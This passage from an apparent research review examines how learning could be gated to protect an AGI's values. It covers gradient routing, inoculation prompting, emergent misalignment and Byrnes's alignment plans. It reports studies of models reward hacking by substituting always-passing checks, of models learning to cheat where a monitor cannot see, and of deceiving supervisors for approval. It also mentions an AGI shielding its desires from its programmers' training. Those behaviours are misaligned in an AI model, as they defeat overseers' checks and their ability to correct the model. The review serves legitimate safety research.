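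Researchers have used similar methods in robots, though mostly on simple tasks. Velez and Clune cite work in which robots with neuromodulated Hebbian learning navigated a maze with moving rewards better than robots with ordinary Hebbian learning.

Rodriguez-Garcia, Mei and Ramaswamy (2024) argue in their review, *Enhancing learning in spiking neural networks through neuronal heterogeneity and neuromodulatory signaling*, that engineers have copied neuromodulation too crudely. Different kinds of real neurons respond differently to the same chemical, but artificial networks often ignore this variety because modelling it requires more parameters. They also value the redundancy of the brain's neuromodulatory systems. As in the visual cortex, this redundancy would make a safety gate harder to shut.

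### Masking activity as well as learning

Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Continually Learn*, restricted learning indirectly, by controlling which neurons were active. Their system, ANML, contains two networks. The first classifies images. The second looks at the same image and produces a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the activity of the first network's units just before its final layer. In that layer, gradient descent changes each weight as follows:

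weight change = η × error × input activity × mask

Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1, the error is 0.5 and the input activity is 0.8. The weight changes by 0.04 with a mask of 1 and by 0.004 with a mask of 0.1. The weight does not change with a mask of 0, but the unit also contributes nothing to the answer.

The researchers trained the mask over 20,000 rounds. In each round, the first network practised on 20 images of one handwritten character. They then measured its errors on that character and on 64 randomly chosen images of others, so the training directly penalised forgetting. They used gradient descent on these errors to improve the mask and the first network's starting weights.

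In the final test, ANML learned 600 unfamiliar characters one after another, seeing 15 images of each only once. It then recognised 63.8% of new images of them. The previous best method, OML, was trained similarly but had no mask, and it scored 18.2%, or 44.2% in a version that changed fewer weights. Guessing would score about 0.2%. ANML scored 71% when it saw the images in shuffled order, which largely removes the problem of forgetting, so learning the characters in sequence lowered its accuracy by only about a tenth.

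The mask cut the proportion of active units from 53% to 6%, which reduced interference between characters. But OML's activity was even sparser, at 4%, so sparseness alone cannot explain the improvement.

Beaulieu and colleagues argue that gating learning alone would not have been enough. An agent could store chess and cycling in separate weights, so that learning one never damaged the other, and still do both badly if both sets of weights controlled its muscles at once. This may be right for skills, but not for Byrnes's detector for other people, which has to keep working while it is not learning. ANML protects a unit's outgoing weights only by silencing the unit. A mask that acts only on gradients protects the weights while leaving the unit active, and some safety researchers already use such masks.

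An advantage of ANML's gate is that new experiences cannot rewrite it during the test, because the mask network's weights stay fixed. But the mask still depends on the image, so someone who chose the images could affect which weights changed.

The obvious alternative to gating is replay, which stores old examples and mixes them with new ones. Beaulieu and colleagues object that replay needs too much storage and computation when there are many tasks, but they do not include it in their main comparisons. *Meta-Learning with Sparse Experience Replay for Lifelong Language Learning* (2020) combines the two, adding occasional replay to ANML's gate for language tasks and using a frozen language model as part of the gating network.

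### Assigning credit without going back in time

Another line of work uses eligibility traces to train recurrent networks, in which activity at one moment depends on activity the moment before. The standard way to train these networks is backpropagation through time. As *Generalising E-prop to Deep Networks* (2025) explains, this method runs the network to the end of a sequence, computes the error and then works backwards through every step. A brain is unlikely to learn this way because it would need a record of each neuron's past states.

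Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, proved that the same gradient can take a different form:

gradient for a weight = sum over time of (learning signal × eligibility trace)

The trace records how the weight has affected the firing of its own postsynaptic neuron, including through slow changes inside that neuron. The synapse can update it as time passes, using only local information. The exact learning signal is harder to obtain, because it includes the effects that a spike will have later through other neurons. The practical method, e-prop, ignores those later effects and uses the errors visible now:

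learning signal for a neuron = sum over outputs of B × (output − target)

Each B is a feedback weight from one output to one neuron. Suppose an output is 0.3 too high, and its feedback weights to two neurons are 0.5 and −0.2. The neurons' learning signals are then 0.15 and −0.06. If one synapse onto each neuron has a trace of 0.4 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first synapse's weight falls by 0.006 and the second's rises by 0.0024. E-prop is therefore a three-factor rule in which every neuron receives its own third factor. Even fixed random feedback weights worked on several tasks.

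In one of these, the network had to count cues on each side of a maze, as Schmidgall and Hays's network later did. Each trial lasted 2.25 seconds, and the learning signals arrived only in the last 0.15 seconds, long after the cues. E-prop still learned the task but took somewhat longer than backpropagation through time. Its success depended on neurons that become harder to excite after they fire and recover slowly, because the traces of these neurons also fade slowly. A network without such neurons failed even with backpropagation through time.

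E-prop also came close to backpropagation through time at recognising speech sounds. When trained with rewards instead of correct answers, it reached a competitive score on the Atari game Pong and matched reference methods on another, Fishing Derby. Earlier systems needed replay or many agents training in parallel, but Bellec and colleagues trained a single agent without replay by gradually lengthening its practice episodes.

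E-prop learns some tasks less well because it ignores later effects. When extra layers of neurons separated the recurrent network from its outputs, backpropagation through time could still learn the cue-counting task, but the tested version of e-prop could not. *Efficient LSTM Training with Eligibility Traces* (2022) reports that e-prop was less accurate than backpropagation through time on handwritten digits presented as a sequence. E-prop also did clearly worse when networks had to learn the values of actions. It took considerably longer to solve one environment and could not reliably solve a version of a pole-balancing task in which the agent saw only part of the situation. However, on a different test of delayed credit, an extended version of e-prop did far better than backpropagation through time in the hardest condition.

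Researchers are still working on these limits. *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* (2025) adapts the method to larger networks with fewer connections per neuron. *Traces Propagation* (2025) notes that e-prop avoids sending errors backward through time but still has to distribute them across the network. It proposes a rule that handles errors across both time and the network using only local information. This aim partly overlaps with that of the Allen Institute's model of local signals between neuron types.

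The reward version of e-prop trains a value function with this rule:

weight change = −η × δ × recent average of (learning signal × trace)

This rule looks like the gated value update, η × G × δ × e, with the learning signal in place of the gate G, except that the learning signal can be negative and so helps set the direction of the change. The rule assigns credit more precisely but doesn't give a supervisor a way to stop value updates.

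### A learning rate for values

*Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Lee, Liebana and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that does gate its value updates. It combines Doya's proposal that acetylcholine sets the learning rate with Yu and Dayan's theory of uncertainty. The agent's learning rate is its uncertainty divided by the sum of that uncertainty and the random variation in outcomes. The agent trains several copies of its value estimates and measures its uncertainty by how much they disagree. Suppose three copies estimate an option's value as 2, 3 and 4, and outcomes have a variance of 2. The variance among the copies is 0.67, so the learning rate is 0.67/2.67, or 0.25. If the estimates are instead 0, 3 and 6, their variance is 6 and the learning rate rises to 0.75. The agent also explores more when the estimates disagree more.

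The test was a game with five options, each giving a random reward around its own average. After every 500 choices, there was a 40% chance that all the averages and variances would change. The agent's learning rate rose after each change and then fell. At first the agent lost more reward than two standard methods, but it did better by the end of each period and lost less overall. Lee and colleagues had tuned those methods' settings, so the comparison is reasonably fair. When they gave the agent the true uncertainties instead of its own estimates, it improved further.

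This gate sets the speed of learning, while the prediction error sets the direction. The gate opens widest when rewards change, because the game requires the agent to adopt new preferences quickly. If somebody hijacked an AGI's reward signal, the sudden change would probably open such a gate when it should stay shut.

### Memories that write while a language model runs

Most language models stop changing their weights once training ends. *Titans* (2025) adds a memory that continues to learn as the model reads. The memory is itself a neural network, and it learns to associate each piece of text with other content. It measures surprise by the gradient of its error: a large gradient means that its weights would have to change a lot to store the new association. Leaving out a term that lets old contents fade, the rule is:

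carried surprise = μ × previous carried surprise − θ × gradient

new weight = old weight + carried surprise

The model computes μ and θ from the text, so both can change from one word to the next. In a memory with a single layer of weights, the gradient is the error multiplied by the input. The first step is then θ × error × input, which closely resembles a gated three-factor rule with θ as the gate. The main differences are that each output here has its own error, as in e-prop, and that the receiving neuron need not have been active.

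The carried surprise differs from an eligibility trace because it already contains the error, so a reward that arrives later cannot reverse its sign. Learning also continues after the gate closes. Suppose a weight is 0.2 and should be 1, the input is 1, and θ and μ are both 0.5. The first update raises the weight by 0.5 × 0.8, to 0.6. If θ then drops to zero while μ stays at 0.5, the carried surprise still adds 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on as the weight approaches 1, so half of the total change happens after the gate closes.

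Surprise is also an imperfect guide to what is worth remembering. *ATLAS* (2025) notes that an event can stay important after it stops being surprising, and proposes a memory that learns from a whole stretch of text at once. It also points out that clearing the memory usually erases everything it has learned. This makes mistakes easy to undo, but it also means these memories have little to do with lasting goals.

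*Titans* reports that the design can handle texts of more than two million tokens (words or parts of words). Its results have been difficult to confirm. *Titans Revisited* (2025) says the original came without code and left several design choices unclear, and it offers a simpler implementation for others to check.

*Nested Learning* (2025) uses time instead of surprise to regulate learning. It treats every part of a model as a memory and updates different parts at different frequencies, which it says makes the system more resistant to catastrophic forgetting. A slow block of weights follows a rule of this kind:

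weight change = −η × accumulated gradient at every Nth step, and 0 at all other steps

This is only loosely a three-factor rule, with a clock as the gate that triggers updates regardless of what the network has learned. If N is 1,000, a thousand approvals obtained by deceit would reach the slow weights in one update instead of a thousand small ones.

### How much credit does the gate deserve?

The evidence is strongest for small tasks, and few of the comparisons include the methods that an engineer would otherwise use.

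| System | Largest test | Main comparison | Did it gate learned values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and Clune | Eight foods in two seasons | Modulation without diffusion | No |
| Miconi and colleagues | Language model with 24 million parameters | Similar network without plasticity | Not directly |
| Beaulieu and colleagues | 600 handwritten characters | Similar training without a mask | No |
| Bellec and colleagues | Speech sounds and Atari games | Backpropagation through time | It trained values but had no separate gate |
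| Lee and colleagues | Game with five options | Two tuned learning methods | Yes |

Gating has not clearly beaten well-tuned ordinary training outside small problems. The fairest test used Miconi and colleagues' small language models, and the gain was under 2%. ANML's improvement was much larger, but part of it may come from silencing irrelevant units rather than from protecting weights. None of the main experiments compares a gate with replay using equal memory and computing time, so it is still unclear which an engineer should prefer.

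These studies also didn't measure whether an agent's goals stayed stable. Lee and colleagues measured lost reward, which favours an agent that changes its preferences when the rewards change. Miconi and colleagues' agents had an output that predicted future reward. Its weights were fixed during an episode, but the connections feeding it were plastic. This is a small-scale version of a frozen value function with changing concepts, but the paper reported only how much reward the agents collected.

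A good score for remembering would not show that a network has learned good values either, because it can retain bad lessons as well as good ones. The learned gates worked because their designers could measure success during training. Beaulieu and colleagues, for example, knew the correct label of every character and could penalise the network for forgetting it. To train a gate on an AGI's values in the same way, designers would need an equally reliable measure of good values. Human approval is not reliable enough, because an agent can gain it by deceiving people.

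## Can present-day training block one kind of learning and let the rest through?

No one can test a gate on a brain-like AGI, but researchers already try to stop large language models from learning some things while still letting them learn everything else. Although their methods were not derived from neuromodulators, they do a similar job and work in far larger networks than those in which engineers have tested gated plasticity.

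### Choosing which weights an example can change

Suppose a developer wants a model that can write children's stories but knows nothing about forests. The obvious method is filtering, or deleting every forest story before training. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) keep those stories but confine what the model learns from them to a part of the network that they later delete.

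1. Before training, they add extra units to some of the network's layers.
2. During training, every unit helps to predict the next word of every story. Standard training then works backwards from the error to find each weight's gradient. At chosen words in forest stories, a mask blocks changes to the original weights in those layers but allows changes to the added ones. Other stories can change both.
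3. After training, they delete the added units, along with whatever the model stored there.

In simplified form, the rule is:

weight change = −η × mask × gradient

If η is 0.1 and the gradient is −0.5 at both an original weight and an added one, training on a forest story raises the added weight by 0.05 and leaves the original unchanged. Unlike ANML's mask, this mask keeps the original units active, which Byrnes's detector for other people would require.

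Filtering depends on finding every forest story. When Cloud and colleagues left some forest stories unlabelled and treated them as ordinary ones, routing removed more of the model's ability with forest stories than filtering did, even after they retrained the model on 64 such stories. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data they routed.

They attribute this robustness to "absorption". Once the added units have learned about forests from labelled stories, they also help to predict unlabelled ones, which leaves less error for the original weights to learn from. The same logic explains the blocking experiments on dopamine, in which a light gained no value because a tone already predicted the reward. A rival method used the added units only on labelled stories, so they could not reduce the error on unlabelled ones, and the method failed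 unless every forest story had a label.

Absorption can also extend to related ideas. In another model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single internal dimension. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". This could be useful or harmful in an AGI. A region that absorbed lessons about flattery might also absorb lessons about tact, and deleting the region would remove both.

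### Imperfect labels and the price of removal

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method into selective gradient masking. The original version masks the error signal as it travels backwards, which disturbs learning in earlier layers and still lets some shared weights change. Shilov and colleagues instead calculate all the gradients normally, then set those of the protected weights to zero. They also switch off the removable part on some ordinary text, so that the model learns to work without it.

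They tested how much leaks past the mask by training a model on stories in English and Spanish, then removing the model's Spanish part. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the removal, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and about 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leak of 0.7%. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these are tiny by current standards.

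A harder test used English Wikipedia, where articles on other subjects also contain some biology. Shilov and colleagues compared masking against two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They expressed the damage as lost training, so a loss of 38% means an ordinary model would have done equally well with 38% less computation.

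| Knowledge tested | Selective masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (loss intended) | 99% | 95–96% | 95–96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | 10% gain | 15% gain |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because the saved computation went to training on other articles. The 5% penalty from masking seems acceptable, but the damage to neighbouring subjects is much larger, and goals may be harder to separate than school subjects.

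The removal was hard to reverse. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match an ordinary model's performance. A model that had learned biology normally and then undergone a standard "unlearning" procedure needed only 13 million. If values behave the same way, controlling an update when it happens would be safer than trying to erase it later.

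*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest pretraining test of this approach. Its method, GRAM, gives each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, its own removable module. Across models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM closely matched the results of data filtering and needed a fifth of the computation to produce five versions of a model.

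With half the labels missing, GRAM again did better than filtering. After removal, the GRAM model performed on the sensitive subjects like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model performed like one 85% of the way through. Neither figure could realistically reach zero, because general text teaches a model something about every subject.

Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary and say that Anthropic, which employs two of them, has not applied it to its production models. They also don't know whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Much of an assistant's character comes from that training, so these results concern what a model knows more than what it tends to do.

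### Making the unwanted update unnecessary

Training can also avoid an unwanted update by removing the error that would cause it. The weights can still change, but there is less error to drive that update.

Preventative steering does this inside the network. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced it in 2025 along with "persona vectors", which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. To find one, researchers record a model's activity while it displays the trait and while it avoids it, then subtract one average from the other. During training they add the vector, v, to the model's activity, h:

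h during training = h + α × v

Here α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the training examples are sycophantic enough to require a shift of 3 units along v. Without steering, training has to change the weights to produce that shift. If the researchers add the 3 units, the weights don't have to change to produce it, and the sycophancy disappears when they stop adding v. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the vector as relieving the model of the need to shift in that direction. If the researchers added 5 units, training might instead change the weights to cancel the extra 2.

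So α matters, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which compares several such methods, found that a strength of 5 worked better than 1. Steering a finished model can also affect its safety in unintended ways, but *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) notes that Chen and Arditi did not check whether their models still refused harmful requests.

Inoculation prompting also blocks one kind of learning and lets the rest through, by adding an instruction to the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained this way normally learns to do both. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English but often still used capitals. An instruction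 about capitals had the opposite effect.

They also trained a model on a mixture in which half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, it answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish half included the instruction, it reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general. Another of their experiments supports this. They first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. Bob corresponds to the tone in a blocking experiment. A similar association between Alice and capital letters worked less well, so the explanation may be incomplete.

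Inoculation can separate two lessons within one example, which a mask chosen example by example cannot do. If the mask routed learning from the Spanish answers to a removable region, learning to write in capital letters would go there too. But inoculation requires someone to know which trait to name. The separation was also imperfect, since inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish weakened its learning of capital letters.

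### When a lesson spreads beyond its topic

Closing the gate whenever a lesson concerns ethics could fail to protect an AGI's values, because lessons on other subjects can also change how a model behaves. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an example, known as emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write code with security flaws also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the insecure code was framed as educational.

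The educational version is the most informative because the code was still insecure and only its apparent purpose had changed. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects malice behind the examples and shifts away from its usual helpful character. This explanation fits less well with their finding that training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also causes emergent misalignment, though they propose that the model detects malice there too.

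Whatever the cause, a gate that sorted lessons by topic would have classed the insecure code as programming and the recorder solos as music, and let both through. Closing the gate on all programming would block the harmful lesson but also keep the AGI from learning anything about programming. The designers would need to know what an example would teach, and they may not be able to tell that from the example itself.

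Inoculation can target the spread. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, from examples of reward hacking (another name for specification gaming) and from the unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviours, such as writing insecure code. A similar-looking instruction that mentioned no fault in the code had no such benefit.

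However, the unwanted behaviour may only have become conditional. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested inoculation on training data that led models to identify as Hitler. The inoculation prompt was an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might.

| Model and prompt at test time | Result |
|---|---|
| Not inoculated | 11% of answers misaligned |
| Inoculated, no system prompt | 2% misaligned, none identify as Hitler |
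| Inoculated, some other test prompts | 13% misaligned |
| Inoculated, with the inoculation prompt itself | 90% identify as Hitler |

A supervisor who tested only the default setting would conclude that the training had worked. With a different inoculation prompt, the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 11% to 6%.

Later work found similar weaknesses. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented marker for "quarantined" training. Every tested prompt that contained the marker increased misalignment, and even a prompt denying that the model was in quarantine often did so. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts bring back the suppressed behaviour more strongly when the internal activity they produce is more like that of the inoculation prompt. Inoculation therefore seems to tie what the model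 learns to a context rather than prevent the learning. An AGI trained this way could behave well until it encountered a situation that resembled its training.

### Gates for a learner that seeks reward

The tests closest to value updates come from reinforcement learning, where the learner can exploit gaps in supervision. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent in a 25-square grid to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The supervisor could identify only some of the objects, and the agent could see which ones. When the researchers penalised the agent for reaching identified ghosts, it learned to avoid those and seek out nearby ghosts that the supervisor could not identify.

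In the routed version, the agent had one module for each object. When the supervisor could tell what the agent had reached, the update went only to the matching module. After training, the researchers used only the diamond module. With 5% of squares under supervision, this worked about as well as the other methods did with 30%.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of units, one to keep and one to delete. Both sets learn unless a monitor flags an attempt at reward hacking, in which case only the set to be deleted learns from it. The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gains no reward by deceiving it.

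In the main test, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return both its solution and the program that checked it. The model could cheat by substituting a check that always passed, removing the rule against using a number twice, or changing the problem. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

| Training method | Cheating after training |
|---|---|
| No intervention | Most attempts, using checks that always passed |
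| Penalty for detected cheating | About 26% of attempts, by removing the rule |
| Added units, but no routing | About 22% |
| Inoculation prompting or preventative steering | Reduced but not eliminated |
| GRAFT, after deletion | Almost none |

The penalty taught the model to cheat where the monitor could not detect it. GRAFT also raised the honest success rate about 16 percentage points above the starting model's.

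The most important comparison for designing a gate comes from six simpler tasks, where Ward and colleagues also tried filtering, which means ignoring flagged attempts altogether. This is equivalent to shutting a gate on those attempts, and it failed in the same way as the penalty. The models still cheated, almost entirely in ways the monitor missed. GRAFT did better by directing the unwanted learning into parameters that could be discarded. One likely reason is that a model already earning its reward through detected cheating has little to gain from finding other ways to cheat. Absorption might contribute too, but Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for it weak.

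GRAFT's training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for several attempts at the same problem, and which attempts count toward that average would matter to anyone building a gate. Suppose two flagged attempts earn 1 each, an honest success earns 1 and an honest failure earns 0. The average is 0.75, so the honest attempts have errors of +0.25 and −0.75. If the gate then excludes the flagged attempts, the protected units receive errors that add up to −0.5, although nothing was wrong with the honest attempts as a group. Ward and colleagues avoid this by leaving flagged attempts out of the average. The average is then 0.5, and the honest attempts' errors of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel. A gate that opens unequally for positive and negative errors causes the same kind of bias.

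The other detail concerns Adam, a standard method for adjusting weights that divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size. If a gate halved every gradient, the estimate would eventually halve too, and the weights would change as fast as before. Ward and colleagues avoid this by computing the estimate from the gradients before they are routed.

GRAFT can still fail. If the model starts cheating on every attempt, it has no honest attempts to learn from. Useful skills can end up in the disposable units and be lost when those units are removed. If undetected cheating differs too much from the detected kind, the remaining units may learn it. The monitors in these experiments also had simpler blind spots than a human supervisor would have.

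Ward and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recordings of coding sessions. Half of the sessions involved cheating, and only a fifth of the cheating was labelled. When explicitly told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while the untrained model and one trained only on honest sessions each cheated on about 30%. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods had similarly low cheating rates. Each method was trained only once, and a model that ignores an instruction is not always safer.

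These experiments show that training can confine knowledge and some habits to removable parts of a network, even when many labels are missing, but not that it can do the same for values in Byrnes's sense. GRAFT's training algorithm has no value function, because it compares attempts with one another instead of learning to predict reward. GRAFT confines a tendency to act in a certain way, whereas a value function would also score plans the agent had never tried.

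Deleting the disposable units also assumes that training ends. A brain-like AGI would keep learning, so its designers would have to run it without the disposable units while still training them. GRAFT has not been tested that way. The disposable units take part in most of the model's attempts during training, so the model cheats throughout. That is tolerable in an arithmetic game, but not in an AGI that is already deployed.

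## How could a gate on value updates be built into a brain-like AGI?

Byrnes again offers the most detailed proposals. He has a theory of how the brain shields its social instincts from misleading experiences, and a separate plan for writing a value directly into an AGI. Together with the evidence on eligibility traces, these proposals suggest several places where a gate could act and several signals that could control it. All of these designs are untested.

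### How the brain might protect compassion

Byrnes set out the theory in a 2024 post, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. It starts from the problem that the Steering Subsystem cannot read the cortex's concepts, yet some innate reaction makes a woman feel distress when she hears that a friend in another city is ill.

Byrnes proposes that small groups of neurons, mostly in the amygdala and parts of the striatum, learn to predict the Steering Subsystem's reactions from activity in the cortex. He calls these groups short-term predictors. For example, an innate circuit detects something scuttling across the floor and makes the heart race. A predictor learns which thoughts accompany this reaction, such as the word "spider" or a certain corner of the basement, and afterwards those thoughts can make the heart race by themselves. The learned detector for other people is also a short-term predictor.

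Such a predictor could easily learn the wrong thing. If a man is daydreaming about a singer when a spider runs past, and the predictor learns from the daydream, the singer will frighten him from then on. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem prevents this by forcing the man's attention onto the spider, which drives out the daydream, and by letting the predictor learn only while he is attending to what he sees. When he imagines or remembers something, the predictor still responds, but its learning rate is zero.

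The gate can also help with reading other people's feelings. Another predictor links a woman's conscious feeling of stress to stress in her own body, and it learns only while she is attending to her body. When she turns to her boss, Zoe, the brainstem briefly withdraws that attention, which pauses the predictor's learning. Any feeling represented in her cortex then is probably about Zoe, so if Zoe looks tense, the predictor responds to Zoe's stress.

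Without the gate, this response would wear off. The woman's own body is calm, so the predictor makes an error each time it responds to Zoe. If its output starts at 1 when the correct output is 0, and it corrects a tenth of the error each time, its output falls to 0.12 after twenty encounters. The predictor would have learned to distinguish Zoe's stress from the woman's own, and the Steering Subsystem would no longer receive any sign of how Zoe feels. Byrnes thinks compassion depends on that sign, because the Steering Subsystem turns a friend's apparent pleasure into reward and a friend's apparent suffering into negative reward.

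In this theory, the gate acts on something that feeds the reward function, rather than on the value function itself. For example, someone might be tempted to amuse her colleagues with an absent friend's secret. As she imagines the friend's hurt, the predictor triggers a negative reward, and an ordinary value update makes betrayal less attractive. If the predictor had unlearned its response, the same update would reflect only the colleagues' laughter. Designers who copied this arrangement could leave value updates running and protect only the learned part of the reward. This would freeze much less of the AGI, but its success would depend on whether the protected part had learned the right thing.

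Byrnes does not know which signal closes the gate. The Steering Subsystem might set the predictor's error to zero, or it might send a separate learning-rate signal, perhaps acetylcholine. Or activity in the cortex may be weaker when it is further removed from the senses, which would leave the predictor less to learn from. He feels "pretty good" about the general mechanism but calls his specific circuits for compassion and spite much more speculative. The revised preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), lists "learning rate modulation from the brainstem" in its abstract among the ideas it describes as supported by neuroscience research.

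That support is indirect, because none of the experiments described so far recorded a social predictor that kept responding while its synapses stopped changing. Byrnes suggests starting the search by finding the brainstem's face detector and studying the neurons it connects to, one group at a time. Some of those neurons should carry the signal that somebody is there. Showing that the signal also controls learning would take a further experiment.

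### Writing a value in, then limiting the others

Byrnes's other proposal leaves out the social instincts. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), he describes what he would try if somebody published a recipe for a dangerous brain-like AGI tomorrow. By "mediocre" he means that the plan might lead to a future much better than the present, though not the best possible one.

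He compares the plan to a person whose greatest hero announces that the moon is wonderful. From then on the moon itself has a high value for her, and so do moon-themed trading cards and the idea of going there. In his simple model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it, so raising the value of one concept raises the score of every plan that includes it. The designers would do the same to an AGI with the concept "human flourishing":

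1. They train the AGI until it understands the concept, and hope that this happens before it is willing and able to resist them.
2. They look for the neurons that become active when, for example, a character in a video says the words "human flourishing".
3. They check what those neurons represent, since the answer might be "a person saying 'human flourishing' in a video".
4. They set the value of that concept extremely high and everything else to zero, or let the older values decay gradually.

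Byrnes thinks that valuing only human flourishing and working out everything else by planning is possible in principle, but unrealistic for an AGI that isn't omniscient. The AGI also needs to value useful steps toward that goal, such as charging its battery, so its learning algorithm has to keep running to give those steps value. In his account, a step that repeatedly serves a valued goal acquires part of the goal's value. He hopes that the step's value stays smaller than the goal's, but admits that the AGI might one day reflect on its life and choose the useful steps over human flourishing.

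The 2023 plan sets no firm limit on such updates. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes adds one. He says the designers could turn off value updates or, more realistically, alter the learning algorithm so that the inserted value never fades and no other value becomes comparably strong. Under the second option, updates would continue indefinitely within those limits. By then he had also become more pessimistic about the plan, partly because the concept itself can drift.

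In his own model, such a ceiling could fail even without drift. If human flourishing has a value of 10 and every other concept is capped at 2, a plan made up entirely of concepts at the cap scores 2. A plan in which human flourishing has a weight of 30% and everything else is neutral scores 3, but it would score only 1 if that weight were 10%. The AGI could therefore prefer its habits whenever flourishing makes up less than a fifth of the thought. Lowering the cap would help, but it would also weaken the habits.

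By 2026 Byrnes was less inclined to lock in any values. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a "value drift dilemma". If designers lock in nothing, not even that torture is bad, they cannot work out what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. But locking something in rules out moral growth and makes the system brittle. He expects that an AGI whose values stay open to change could use foresight to preserve the ones that matter to it. The AGI would then control its own value updates, which is reassuring only if its values are already good.

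### Three places to put a gate

Byrnes's candidate signals would not all act at the same point in the learning process. Weaker activity in the cortex would leave a smaller eligibility trace, while a zero error or a zero learning rate would stop an existing trace from changing the weight. The biology adds a further possibility, because synaptic tagging lets a weight change at once and then decides whether the change lasts. An engineer could therefore put a gate in any of three places:

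- **Trace formation.** The gate controls how much of a trace an experience leaves. The nearest biological precedent is Seol and colleagues' visual cortex, where the receptors already active at the time of a pairing determined whether it had any effect.
- **Conversion.** The gate controls whether the error can turn a trace into a weight change, much as noradrenaline did in He and colleagues' slices when it arrived after the pairing.
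- **Consolidation.** The gate controls which provisional changes become permanent, as in tagging.

The choice matters whenever the gate opens or closes between an experience and its reward. For example, an AGI's designers might not want it to learn from visitors, so they keep the gate shut until a visitor leaves at 1 second. The AGI flatters the visitor at time 0, but the visitor's praise arrives late, producing an error of +1 at 1.5 seconds. The learning rate is 0.1, the flattery would normally leave a trace of 1, and τ is 1 second.

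By the time the error arrives, the trace has shrunk to exp(−1.5), or 0.223, so the weight change is 0.1 × 1 × 0.223, or 0.022. A gate on conversion alone has already reopened, so the value of flattery rises as much as it would have with no gate. A gate on trace formation was shut when the flattery took place, so there is no trace for the error to act on and the change is 0. A gate on consolidation stores the 0.022 provisionally until somebody approves or rejects it.

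A gate on trace formation has the opposite weakness. If the designers leave the gate open at time 0 and shut it from 1 to 2 seconds, perhaps because they have just noticed someone tampering with the reward, the trace already exists when the false error arrives, so the error still changes the values.

| Where the gate acts | Shut during the experience, open at the error | Open during the experience, shut at the error |
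|---|---|---|
| Trace formation | 0 | 0.022 |
| Conversion | 0.022 | 0 |
| Formation and conversion | 0 | 0 |
| Consolidation | 0.022, held for approval | 0.022, held for approval |

Gating both formation and conversion is therefore the safest of the options that act immediately, but it blocks the most learning. For example, an honest answer given before the visitor arrived would not be reinforced if its reward came during the visit.

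Designers could repair a gate on conversion in two ways without adding a second gate. They could keep it shut until the unwanted traces have faded. A trace falls below 1% of its original size after about 4.6 time constants, which is less than five seconds if τ is 1 second, but two weeks if τ is three days, as might suit a supervisor who discovers things late. Or they could erase every trace just before reopening the gate. That stops the flattery from having any effect, but it also erases legitimate traces from before the visit. An honest answer given half a second before the flattery would still have a trace of 0.135 when the error arrived, and erasing it would prevent a deserved change of 0.014 if the error included a reward for honesty.

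### Holding a change for approval

Consolidation gives a supervisor more time than the other two, since the supervisor can wait until the consequences are clear before deciding. In tagging experiments, however, the provisional change affects the synapse immediately. An engineer could avoid this by having the AGI store two numbers for each weight, the lasting value that guides its behaviour and a proposed change that has no effect on behaviour until the supervisor approves it.

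Byrnes mentions something similar in a footnote to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. An AGI might build itself a button to pause, inspect and roll back updates after the learning algorithm has calculated them but before the weights change. He offers this as a way for an AGI to protect its own desires from its programmers' training. The programmers could build the same mechanism and control it themselves.

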